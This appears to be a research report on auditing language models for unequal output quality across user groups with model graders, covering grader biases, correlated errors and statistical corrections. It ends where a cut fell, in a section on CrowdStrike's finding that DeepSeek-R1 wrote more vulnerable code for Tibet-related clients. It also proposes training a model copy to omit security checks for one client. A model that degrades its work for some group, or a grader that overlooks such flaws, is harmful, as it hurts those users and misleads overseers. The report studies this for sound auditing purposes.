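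Whole-number marks hid much of the effect. For accepted papers, Ministral 8B gave the same mark in 94.2% of comparisons between a higher- and a lower-ranked university. The higher-ranked university got the better mark in 4.3% and the lower-ranked one in 1.5%. The researchers then averaged all the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. On this finer scale, the higher-ranked university was ahead in 68.6% of comparisons and behind in 26.6%. All seven models that allowed this calculation favoured higher-ranked universities. Gender effects were smaller and varied in direction.

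These percentages show how often one university scored higher, even if only by 0.01 on a ten-point scale, so they are good evidence that the preference is consistent but not that it is large. The preference did sometimes affect the final mark. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher-ranked university a better whole-number mark in 25.2% of comparisons and a worse one in 7.4%. Some reviews even included the reason, such as possible "resource constraints" at the University of Lagos.

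*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the penalty for having an author at a low-prestige university. The study submitted ten published papers to GPT-4o-mini under 40 invented names, with the author at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities in the same states. Each combination of paper, name and university was repeated 50 times, giving 80,000 responses to each question. A low-prestige university reduced the quality score by 1.0% when the model acted as editor and by 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. The editor's penalty remained significant after Holm's correction in the physical, biological and social sciences. The author's gender and race changed the scores by at most 0.3% on average.

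The 80,000 responses cover only ten papers and four universities. The published standard errors account for clustering by author name, which treats the papers and universities as fixed. The estimated penalty is precise for this set, but it could be noticeably larger or smaller for other papers and universities.

An August 2026 audit, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion. Alharbi gave 165 newer ICLR papers to two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, with the author's identity hidden or with the author listed at a prestigious or an obscure university. Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. Identity had no significant effect on how many errors the models found, and the average scores were almost the same.

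| | Hidden | High prestige | Low prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

The two audits' results may be closer than their conclusions suggest. In Alharbi's data, low prestige lowers the score by 0.06 points with one model and 0.05 with the other, or about 0.8% and 0.7%. Both drops are within the range of drops that Howell and colleagues found, 0.6% to 1.0%. In a study of 165 papers, a difference this small can easily be reported as no difference, and Alharbi did not test whether the scores were equivalent within a margin.

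The design also made an effect harder to find. The obscure universities were fictitious, so the models had no learned associations with them, while Howell and colleagues used real ones. More seriously, the two models barely distinguished good papers from bad. Without figures, their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for every category of paper, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. Under ordinary instructions, the models found 12.1% of the planted errors. Graders that give nearly every paper a seven can show little bias, but that doesn't make them safe to use in an audit.

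This evidence best supports a small penalty for institutional prestige. The evidence of gender and race bias is weaker and less consistent. A bias of around 1% would be harmless when comparing groups with a large gap, but it could matter in an audit meant to detect a gap of one or two points.

### Security reviewers and the text around the code

Model graders react strongly to the text around code when judging its security, even though security seems more objective than the merit of a story, since a program either contains a weakness or it doesn't. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models 435 vulnerable samples of C and C++ code and 435 harmless counterparts. In one comparison, the prompt credited the code either to a principal security engineer who had worked at Google's Project Zero or to a newly hired junior developer. In another, it said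 that an automated check had marked the code as safe or as vulnerable.

The table shows how many percentage points more often a model flagged the code when the prompt named the junior developer instead of the engineer, or when the prompt reported a "vulnerable" verdict instead of a "safe" one.

| Model | Junior author: vulnerable code | Junior author: harmless code | Earlier verdict: vulnerable code | Earlier verdict: harmless code |
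|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +25.1 | −9.4 | −13.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +18.4 | +40.9 | +44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +3.4 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | −5.8 | −9.3 | −10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | −1.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 |

Within each comparison, the added text changed how often the model flagged vulnerable code and harmless code by similar amounts. It made the model more or less likely to flag code in general, but no better at distinguishing vulnerable code from harmless code. If a group cue had the same effect on a grader, it could create a false gap between user groups.

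A reputation unrelated to security can also affect a grader's verdicts. When the prompt contrasted a long-standing contributor known for efficient code with a newcomer whose earlier work had been inefficient, Llama 3.3 flagged vulnerable code 46 percentage points more often under the newcomer's name. A label can change individual verdicts even when its average effect is near zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 12 vulnerable samples under the engineer's name that it flagged under the junior developer's, and did the reverse with 15 others.

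Half of the samples were vulnerable, and in the authorship experiments only 49% to 55% of the code that the models flagged was vulnerable, so their flags were hardly better than guesses. Context probably matters less where a grader can recognise the weakness. Consistent with this, author labels moved the detection rate by about 17 points on average for weaknesses that require reasoning about what the program does, and by about 9 points for those with a recognisable pattern.

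Shahriar and colleagues also varied the instructions. Every model flagged more code when the prompt stressed the consequences of missing a weakness than when it stressed those of false alarms. The difference was 14 to 36 points for vulnerable C and C++ samples. Using the same instructions for both groups prevents this effect from directly creating a gap between them. Author descriptions and earlier verdicts are riskier because they can vary from one response to the next.

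Irrelevant text can also make a grader less accurate. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked models which of two pieces of code was better, after adding various cues to the prompt. Accuracy usually rose when a cue favoured the correct choice and often fell sharply when it favoured the wrong one. On the task of writing software tests, a distracting addition cut a GPT-based grader's accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%. A sentence about the client's religion or hobby is a similar distraction, and in a group-cue test it appears in only one version of the task.

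Neither study varied the client's nationality, religion or politics. Since the security grader responded to reputation, it is reasonable to suspect that it would respond to those cues too. The direction of the effect is hard to predict, because GPT-5.2's results were reversed.

### Traces left in the response

A model grader can sometimes infer a writer's identity even after the explicit cue is removed. Howell and colleagues took the authors' names off the ten papers in their study and found that GPT-4o-mini could still name who wrote six of them. The final papers had appeared after the model's training data ended, but drafts or press coverage had circulated earlier. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised the papers.

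A language model's reply to an ordinary user reveals less about the user, but it often follows the user's own style. Someone who writes informally may get an informal answer, and a model given a description of the user may include a culture-specific greeting, as in Gupta and colleagues' study. If a grader is biased against the style of the replies a group receives, that group's scores will be lower.

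Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how style affects grades. They wrote model answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay topics, then rewrote every answer with grammar mistakes, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked all versions out of ten. The rewritten essays got lower marks than the originals, despite instructions to ignore grammar, style and informal language.

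| Change to the essay | Marks lost with Llama | Marks lost with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Of the 12 comparisons in mathematics and programming, only Qwen's penalty of 0.40 marks for non-native phrasing in mathematics was significant. After correction for the study's 18 comparisons, neither that penalty nor Qwen's penalty for grammar mistakes in essays would be significant, but the other five essay penalties would still be.

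The contrast between subjects makes sense because a correct equation is easy to recognise in any style. But each comparison had only 20 answers, and the models gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks whatever their quality. Those marks did not correlate with the human marks, so the absence of bias in mathematics partly reflects lenient grading. In the essay comparison, the human marks applied to each question rather than to each version of an answer, so they can't confirm that an informal essay kept every part of the original argument. Some of the 1.90-mark deduction may be fair if the informal version made a point vaguer.

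For an audit, the study suggests that style is a minor problem when graders check code or calculations but a serious one when they judge open-ended answers as a whole. A checklist of required items probably falls in between, depending on how much interpretation each item needs. Jadhav and colleagues graded answers written to resemble students' work, so the size of the effect on a language model's own replies is unknown.

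Text can carry a recognisable trace of the model that produced it without causing bias. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, a simple statistical classifier could identify which of ten models had chosen a set of story ingredients 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet the models did not favour their own selections once the researchers had adjusted for quality and strictness. To find out whether a trace affects the grade, a tester has to change the trace and see whether the grade changes.

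### Shared blind spots

A grader with no answer key has to judge a response by what it learned in training. If it learned the same error as the graded model, it will accept the wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on about 81% of them. The new measure, called CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

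CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer to a multiple-choice question. If one model assigns probabilities of 70% and 30% to two options and the other assigns 60% and 40%, it is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. The chance agreement depends on a₁ and a₂, the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and on the number of options m:

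chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

The last part covers cases in which both models happen to pick the same wrong option. If both models average 80% accuracy on four-option questions, chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, CAPA is 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers by 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the graded models' real accuracy. The partial correlations between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice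 version of the questions, which has an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

Chae and colleagues used a different task when they found that self-preference disappears in blind grading, so their result need not conflict with this one. Choosing story ingredients has no right answer, so there is no false belief for two models to share. On the exam questions, which do have right answers, a shared mistake leads directly to a higher mark. Both results fit the idea that graders without labels favour shared beliefs rather than themselves as such. The evidence is correlational, though, and Goel and colleagues note that showing a cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

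In a comparison of 130 models grouped into five bands of ability, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The multiple-choice tests used in that comparison are now old, but newer results are consistent with the finding.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs from a public benchmark. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (interval 0.42 to 0.68), compared with 0.20 for five small open models that were right 66% of the time. Differences in difficulty between pairs, as measured by the small models' mistakes, did not explain the correlation among the three larger models. On 300 pairs about safety, the three models' accuracy fell to 71%, but the correlation was still 0.60.

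Choosing a grader from another company doesn't solve the problem. On the main benchmark, strong models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Hossain and colleagues tested whether training models on preferences explains the high correlations and found that it didn't in small models. The cause is still unknown.

Faulty reference labels could account for part of the correlation between graders' errors. When a label is wrong, every model that chooses correctly is counted as making the same error, and this matters most for models that are usually right. Suppose two graders make unrelated errors on 5% of pairs, and 3% of the labels are wrong. Their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.33 even though their real errors are unrelated. Hossain and colleagues showed that random label errors hardly change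 the correlation among their ten weaker graders, but those graders were wrong far more often, so the result doesn't show how much label errors affect the strongest models.

Checklists don't remove shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automatic grader. The two kinds made correlated errors, and this remained true with each vendor's more advanced version. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at higher effort. Possible explanations include literal reading of the criteria, similar training and disagreement among the human raters. In an audit of completeness, two quite different graders may therefore overlook the same missing item.

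### Why agreement between graders is weak evidence

If three graders independently have a 92% chance of being right, a second opinion is valuable. When one of them is wrong, another will be wrong only 8% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.56, the figure is about 60%:

0.08 + 0.56 × (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.60

The design effect, which showed why five runs of a task are not five independent results, also applies to panels of graders. For k graders whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent graders is:

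k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people on each question. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine graders equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more graders could not raise the equivalent number above 2.6. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

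When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. People disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the answers counted as wrong are minority opinions. Still, agreement among nine graders does not make a result nearly certain.

Language models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

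Counting every grader's vote as a separate observation also makes p-values too small. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses and had ten small graders vote on each pair. For one kind of task, an analysis that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the draws. Treating each pair as one observation reduced this to 52%. In an audit, each task is likewise one observation, however many graders mark it.

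A panel of graders can be unreliable even when the average correlation among them is low. In some of Hossain and colleagues' experiments, errors were concentrated in a minority of the graders, and the measured correlation fell even as the majority vote became less reliable. If three graders on a panel of ten share a blind spot about one political topic, an average over all topics and graders may not reveal it.

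### From shared errors to a hidden gap

Shared errors are most dangerous when the group cue produces a kind of flaw that graders tend to miss. Suppose a cue raises the flaw rate from 10% to 13%, and each additional flaw is a missing security check. If the grader catches 90% of ordinary flaws but only 10% of the missing checks, and raises no false alarms, it will report a gap of 0.3 percentage points instead of 3. Other graders that miss the same checks would also report too small a gap, so their agreement wouldn't reveal the error.

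That danger is an inference from separate findings. None of the experiments described here tested a grader on output from a model of the same family that was known to do worse work for a particular group. They show that graders share mistakes and favour models similar to themselves, but not that they overlook the mistakes a group cue causes.

A researcher could test this by starting from a quality gap that arose in ordinary training and that human experts or working attacks had confirmed, then comparing the gap reported by graders from the same model family with the gap reported by other graders. A weaker test would train a copy of a model to omit a security check for one kind of client, have the original model grade the copy's programs, and use real attacks to find which programs were vulnerable. This could reveal lenient grading of a related model's output, but it could miss errors that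 neither model recognizes, because the original would still be able to recognize that the check was necessary.

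## How can grading be made less dependent on a biased model?

A tester can replace the model grader with a mechanical check, hide the user's group from the grader, or use trusted labels to measure and correct the grader's errors. Mechanical checks depend least on a model, but they cover only part of what makes a response good.

### Answer keys, tests and scanners

Answer keys and unit tests are well suited to grading correctness. They apply the same rule to every response, but they miss anything the rule doesn't cover. For example, a program can pass all its tests and still expose a password, and a correct medical answer can omit a necessary warning.

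Grading with an answer key can still be biased between groups, because a script has to find the answer in the response before checking it. Fiedler had two models answer 1,351 mathematics questions five times each, and dropped 61 questions because neither model ever gave its answer in the expected format. If a group cue changes the format of the replies, these failures will occur mostly in one group. The tester should count the answers the script can't read separately for each group and check some by hand.

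The most direct way to check a program's security is to run it and attack it. A successful attack proves that the weakness exists, whoever the client was. But this method can only find weaknesses that the tester wrote an attack for, so a test for database attacks will miss a password stored as plain text.

Source-code scanners (static analysis) are cheaper and cover more kinds of weakness. But if a scanner catches only 18% of weaknesses, as in the benchmark De Moura and colleagues cite, and raises no false alarms, true rates of 10% and 12% appear as 1.8% and 2.2%. Detecting that difference takes about 23,500 programs per group, compared with 3,840 for a perfect grader. A scanner's error rates can also differ between groups, for example if the cue leads the model to use a software library that the scanner's rules don't cover.

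Tasks with an answer key can also be used to check a model grader without extra labeling, which is how Fiedler used them. But the results may not carry over to other tasks. When Mistral Large graded the same model in both subjects, Youden's J was 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology.

### Checklists and blinding

A checklist works well for grading completeness. If the tester writes the required items before seeing any responses, the grader only has to decide whether each item is present, so style has less influence on the grade. A checklist misses errors that nobody anticipated, such as a false statement added to an otherwise complete answer. A model usually still decides whether each item is present, so its blind spots still affect the grade.

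Blinding means hiding the group from the grader, and it helps with all three outcomes. The tester has to remove the cue from the prompt, and also remove greetings, names and similar traces from the response. If the response still refers to "your beekeepers' association" when the prompt no longer does, the grader may mark the phrase as an error. Fixed rules are safer than asking a model to paraphrase the response, because a paraphrase may fix a flaw or introduce one. Even fixed rules can remove something useful, such as a code comment that warns about a security risk.

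The tester can check the blinding by having another model guess the group from each edited response. With 1,000 responses, half from each group, random guesses would usually be right 47% to 53% of the time. Clearly higher accuracy means that traces of the group remain, although it doesn't show that they affect the grades. Blinding can't remove shared blind spots or grading errors that arise because the two groups' responses have different mixes of flaws.

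### Panels and experts

A panel of graders suits open-ended judgements, such as whether an explanation covers a point adequately. Combining their grades averages out errors specific to one model, but not errors the models share. Shared errors are common even among models from different companies, so panels work best when their members use different methods, for example an attack, a scanner and a model. Reporting the gap separately for each grader also shows whether the result depends on one of them. Responses on which the graders disagree are worth sending to an expert, but reviewing only those would miss every error that all the graders make.

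Human experts can judge all three outcomes, including security weaknesses that depend on how a client will use the program. They are slow and expensive, they overlook subtle flaws, and they may have their own biases about the groups. They need the same blinding as a model and shouldn't see the model's grades. Two experts should label each response independently to show how far their labels can be trusted. The corrections described next treat expert labels as the truth, so any bias in the labels passes into the corrected result.

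### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the earlier formula for the measured flaw rate to recover the true one:

corrected flaw rate = (measured flaw rate + specificity − 1) / J

Suppose a grader flags 13.5% of 5,000 responses. Experts label another 200 randomly chosen responses and find 20 flawed and 180 sound. The grader flags 18 of the 20 flawed responses, a sensitivity of 90%, and passes 171 of the 180 sound ones, a specificity of 95%. J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 0.85, and the corrected flaw rate is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 10%.

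The estimates of sensitivity and specificity are themselves uncertain. Lee and colleagues use a formula that includes this uncertainty. For a measured rate r, a corrected rate p, n graded responses, and m₁ flawed and m₀ sound responses among the expert labels, it is:

standard error² = [r(1 − r)/n + p² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀] / J²

In the example, the 95% interval runs from 6.1% to 13.9%. More than 90% of the variance comes from the 200 labels, so grading more responses would barely narrow the interval. Treating the grader's error rates as exactly known would give an interval of 8.9% to 11.1%, which is far too narrow.

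Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Intervals based on its raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy values where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals, which used 200 labels, contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

They then tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the corrected intervals contained a model's true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to find a two-point gap.

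Correction can also make a good grader's results worse. GPT-4.1's raw scores put six models in the right order in 86% of trials. Correcting those scores with labels for 10% of the data reduced that figure to 46%. In a separate comparison with labels for 40% of the data, correction raised the figure from 61% to 75%.

### When expert labels alone are better

The tester can also calculate the flaw rate directly from the labels, without the grader. In the example, the 200 labels alone give an interval of 5.8% to 14.2%, hardly wider than the corrected interval, which also uses the 5,000 model grades.

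Lee and colleagues derived how accurate a grader must be for its corrected estimate to be more precise than labels alone, assuming the tester can grade unlimited responses at no cost. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85.4% when half of the responses are flawed. By the same formula, the requirement rises to 93% when 10% are flawed and 99% when 1% are. The Rogan-Gladen correction is therefore seldom worthwhile for rare, severe flaws.

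Lee and colleagues placed seven graders on this scale for Chatbot Arena. None met the requirement, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, even the weaker GPT-4.1-mini met it. The comparison applies only to the Rogan-Gladen correction, and another method gets more information from the same labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) compares the expert labels with the model's grades on a random sample of responses, then uses the difference to correct the result for the full set. For a paired test with 10,000 tasks, the steps might be:

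1. The model grades both versions of every task and finds a gap of 3.0 points.
2. The tester draws 500 tasks at random, and blinded experts label both versions of each.
3. On those 500 tasks, the experts' labels give a gap of 1.2 points and the model's grades give 2.8. The model has overstated the gap by 1.6 points.
4. The tester subtracts 1.6 from 3.0, which leaves a corrected gap of 1.4 points.
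5. The confidence interval combines the random error from the 10,000 tasks with that from the 500.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the model's grades a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

corrected gap = experts' gap on the sample + λ × (model's gap on all tasks − model's gap on the sample)

With λ = 1 the estimate is the 1.4 points above, and with λ = 0 it is the experts' 1.2. PPI++ estimates the best λ from the data, so a poor grader has little influence. With enough labels, the result is at least as precise as an estimate from the labels alone.

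*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives a formula for how many labels the model's grades are worth:

effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all responses))

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the model's grades and the experts' labels. In the example with a 10% flaw rate, ρ² is about 0.56, and the 200 labels combined with the model's grades give about the same precision as 430 labels alone. The interval is about 7.2% to 12.8%, compared with 6.1% to 13.9% from the Rogan-Gladen correction.

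The benefit is smaller in a paired test, because ρ² then measures agreement on the *difference* between the two versions of a task. With the same grader, 10% discordance and independent errors, ρ² is about 0.41, so even with unlimited grading, each label is worth only 1.7 labels used without the grader. The same paper recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a grader with a ρ² below 0.2.

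PPI requires the labelled responses to be a random sample of the responses being tested. Suppose the tester reuses labels from an older set in which 25% of responses were flawed. The example grader overstated the flaw rate by 1.25 points in the older set, but overstates it by 3.5 points in the new one. Plain PPI (with λ = 1) would subtract 1.25 points instead of 3.5 and report a flaw rate of 12.25% instead of the true 10%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 10%, provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, which is why Lee and colleagues favour it.

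### Why groups can't share calibration labels

Because Rogan-Gladen tolerates different flaw rates, it is tempting to label one group's responses and reuse the estimated sensitivity and specificity for every other group. Fiedler shows why this is risky. When two groups share these estimates, the specificity term cancels and the correction simply divides the measured gap by J. In the notation used earlier for unequal grading errors, the result is:

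corrected gap = true gap + [(change in sensitivity) × p₂ − (change in specificity) × (1 − p₂)] / J

The correction removes the shrinkage caused by equal errors but multiplies the false gap caused by unequal errors by 1/J. In the earlier example, a three-point loss of specificity created a false gap of 2.4 points. Shared correction increases it to 2.8 points, and with a J of 0.4 it would increase to 6. Dividing by J also widens the confidence interval in the same proportion, so the false gap stays about as statistically significant as before.

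In Fiedler's study, the graders wrongly placed Gemma behind Qwen on the biology questions. Fiedler corrected Mistral Large's grades of both models on these questions, first with labels for Qwen's answers only, then with labels for both models' answers.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 points | – |
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels for Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
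| Rogan-Gladen, labels for both models | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, labels for both models | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The sign reversal Fiedler describes was already present in the raw grades. Shared correction made the measured gap 2.6 times as large because J for Qwen was only 0.38. Using separate labels removed the false certainty but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ got the direction of the gap right, but its interval excluded the true value. None of these corrections made the grader adequate for the task.

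In mathematics, the true difference was 0.3 points. The measured difference was −4.6 points, and shared correction changed it to −8.9, with an interval that excluded zero. This happened even though the two models' J values did not differ significantly, so a non-significant difference in J doesn't show that sharing the correction is safe. PPI++ with separate labels gave −0.7 points (interval −5.0 to 3.4).

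Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J, with intervals. Measuring that difference requires labels for both models, so checking whether sharing is safe takes much of the labour that sharing was supposed to save. A user group in an audit plays the same role as a model in Fiedler's study, so each group needs its own labels.

### How many labels that takes

The next table shows how much expert labeling is needed when every group has its own labels. It assumes a paired test with 10% discordance, 10,000 graded tasks per group, PPI++ and the example grader. Experts label the same tasks for every group, so the labels for the version without a cue can be reused in every comparison.

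| Labelled tasks per group | Smallest detectable gap | Labels for 5 groups | 20 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | over 10 points | 180 | 630 | 3,030 |
| 300 | 4 points | 1,800 | 6,300 | 30,300 |
| 1,250 | 2 points | 7,500 | 26,250 | 126,250 |

Without the model grader, experts would have to label 1,950 tasks per group for the last row, so using it saves about a third of their work. These figures are for a single comparison. With a Bonferroni correction, the last row requires about 1.6 times as many labels for 5 groups, 2.1 times as many for 20 and 2.7 times as many for 100.

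If the grader's errors depend on something measurable, such as the length of a response, the tester might need fewer labels. Lee and colleagues suggest, for example, estimating error rates separately for short and long responses and combining the corrected results. The tester could then pool labels from all groups within each length category, but only if length explains the whole difference in grading error between groups. Checking that would also require labels from each group.

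### False positives in small studies

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* introduces evalstats, free software that applies PPI to common significance tests. The paper compares corrected and uncorrected grades in simulations where no real difference exists, and shows that how closely a judge agrees with human raters poorly predicts the risk of a false finding.

For pass-or-fail grades, researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A higher kappa lowered the risk of false positives, but a strongly biased grader with a kappa of 0.81, conventionally called "almost perfect", still produced them about 37% of the time. On five-point scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small, consistent bias becomes statistically significant when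 a grader has little random error. After correction, the false-positive rate stayed close to the intended 5% across nine kinds of test and about 3.7 million simulated trials.

In a demonstration with real essays, biased grading gave a misleading result even though the study followed most of the usual advice. A panel of six models from six providers scored 860 student essays on four topics. Two trained raters also scored 30 randomly chosen essays per topic, and their scores agreed with the panel's average at a kappa of 0.66, usually described as "substantial". The panel's scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six comparisons between pairs of topics remained significant after Holm's correction. But trained raters had scored all 860 essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The panel had overrated essays on one topic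 by 0.15 marks and slightly underrated those on another.

With PPI, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Repeating the analysis with 300 different random choices of labelled essays gave a significant overall difference 5% of the time. The uncorrected result was the same in every repetition, because it didn't use the labels.

Correction can also reveal a difference that grader bias has obscured. In a simulated example with 60 tasks, new instructions improved a model's writing by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter, and the grader was biased towards long answers. Over 60 repetitions, the average estimated gain was 0.24 points using the raw grades and 1.46 points using PPI with 15 labels per version.

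The software will not apply the correction with fewer than 15 labels per group, and the paper recommends at least 30. That is enough to keep the false-positive rate under control but far too few to find a small quality gap, as the labelling table shows. The tester must keep the labelled responses separate from any examples used to improve the grader's instructions. Otherwise the grader will look more accurate on the labelled sample than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

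### Groups that nobody listed

All these corrections require the tester to know which groups to compare. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a method, CaLLM, intended to reduce grading bias for groups that nobody has specified. CaLLM adjusts the model's stated confidence in its verdicts. A grader is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. It is *multicalibrated* if this also holds within each of many groups.

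CaLLM starts with a set of comparisons that people have already judged. It converts the text of each pair of responses into a list of numbers and uses these numbers to search for regions where the grader is consistently overconfident or underconfident. It then adjusts the grader's confidence in those regions, which changes the verdict if the confidence crosses 50%.

On five sets of human preferences, CaLLM reduced the worst calibration error among 1,000 automatically generated groups by a median of 52%, compared with about 25% for the best alternative. CaLLM was also more accurate than the unadjusted grader, by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

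Naming the groups reduced the error further. On the largest dataset, with 73,900 comparisons, the worst error related to response length was 22.5%. CaLLM reduced it to 5.6% without information about length, and to 2.8% with information about which response was longer. On the smallest dataset, with 709 comparisons, CaLLM's advantage over the best alternative for unspecified groups was only about 1%.

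The method also protects rare groups less well. Other things being equal, its guaranteed limit on a named group's error is ten times looser if the group is 100 times rarer. CaLLM can't correct a pattern that the numerical representation doesn't capture. The experiments covered preferences between two responses and biases related to their order, length and source, not flaw rates for different users. In an audit, multicalibration could make a screening grader fairer, but the tester would still need expert labels to confirm a gap of a few points.

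### A two-stage audit and its cost

Having experts label every group thoroughly is too expensive for most audits, so a sensible design uses the model to choose which groups they label. Suppose again that 10 of 100 groups have a real two-point gap, that generating and grading a response costs $0.05, and that an expert label costs $10.

In the first stage, a blinded model grades the responses for all 100 groups, except where unit tests or attacks can be used instead. The tester then flags groups at a false discovery rate of 20%. With the example grader, the test needs about 4,800 tasks per group to match the power of 1,950 perfectly graded tasks. At that size, this stage would flag about eight groups, six or seven of them correctly.

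In the second stage, the tester collects responses to 10,000 new tasks for each flagged group. Blinded experts label about 2,150 of each group's tasks, and PPI++ combines their labels with the model's grades. This gives 80% power to detect a two-point gap after a Bonferroni correction for the eight flagged groups. Experts also label 40 randomly chosen tasks from each of the other 92 groups, in both versions, to look for gaps that the screen missed.

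| | Screen with 4,800 tasks | Screen with 9,600 tasks | Expert labels for all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups flagged | 8 | 12 | – |
| Cost of screening | $24,000 | $48,000 | – |
| Cost of checking flagged groups | $198,000 | $311,000 | – |
| Cost of sampling the rest | $74,000 | $70,000 | – |
| Total cost | $296,000 | $430,000 | $3.5 million |
| Real gaps confirmed, out of 10 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 8.0 |

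The larger screen is the better choice here because it confirms almost as many real gaps as labelling every group, at about an eighth of the cost. Most of its extra cost comes from checking the additional groups it flags.

The figures in the table apply only if the grader makes equal errors for every group. If it doesn't, the screen will flag more groups by mistake. Checking each wrongly flagged group costs about $22,000, but the expert labels should correct the mistake. A gap hidden by the grader's errors is harder to catch. In the smaller design, the 3,680 labelled tasks from the unflagged groups could reveal an average gap of about 1.5 points across those groups. A four-point gap confined to 10 of the 92 groups would probably go undetected, because it would raise the average gap by only 0.4 points. If the tester has a specific reason to suspect a group, such as complaints from its members,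 experts should check that group even if the screen doesn't flag it.

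## How well do published findings of unequal quality stand up?

In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the prompt named no client. The rate was 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. The company thinks it unlikely that the developer deliberately trained the model to write insecure code.

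### One result out of 120

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the request. The basic version was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". The other 120 versions added a client, a place or group, or both. Five runs of each task gave 250 responses per version and 30,250 per model.

CrowdStrike published no p-value for the Tibet result. The p-values below were calculated for this report from the published rates, assuming the 250 responses are independent.

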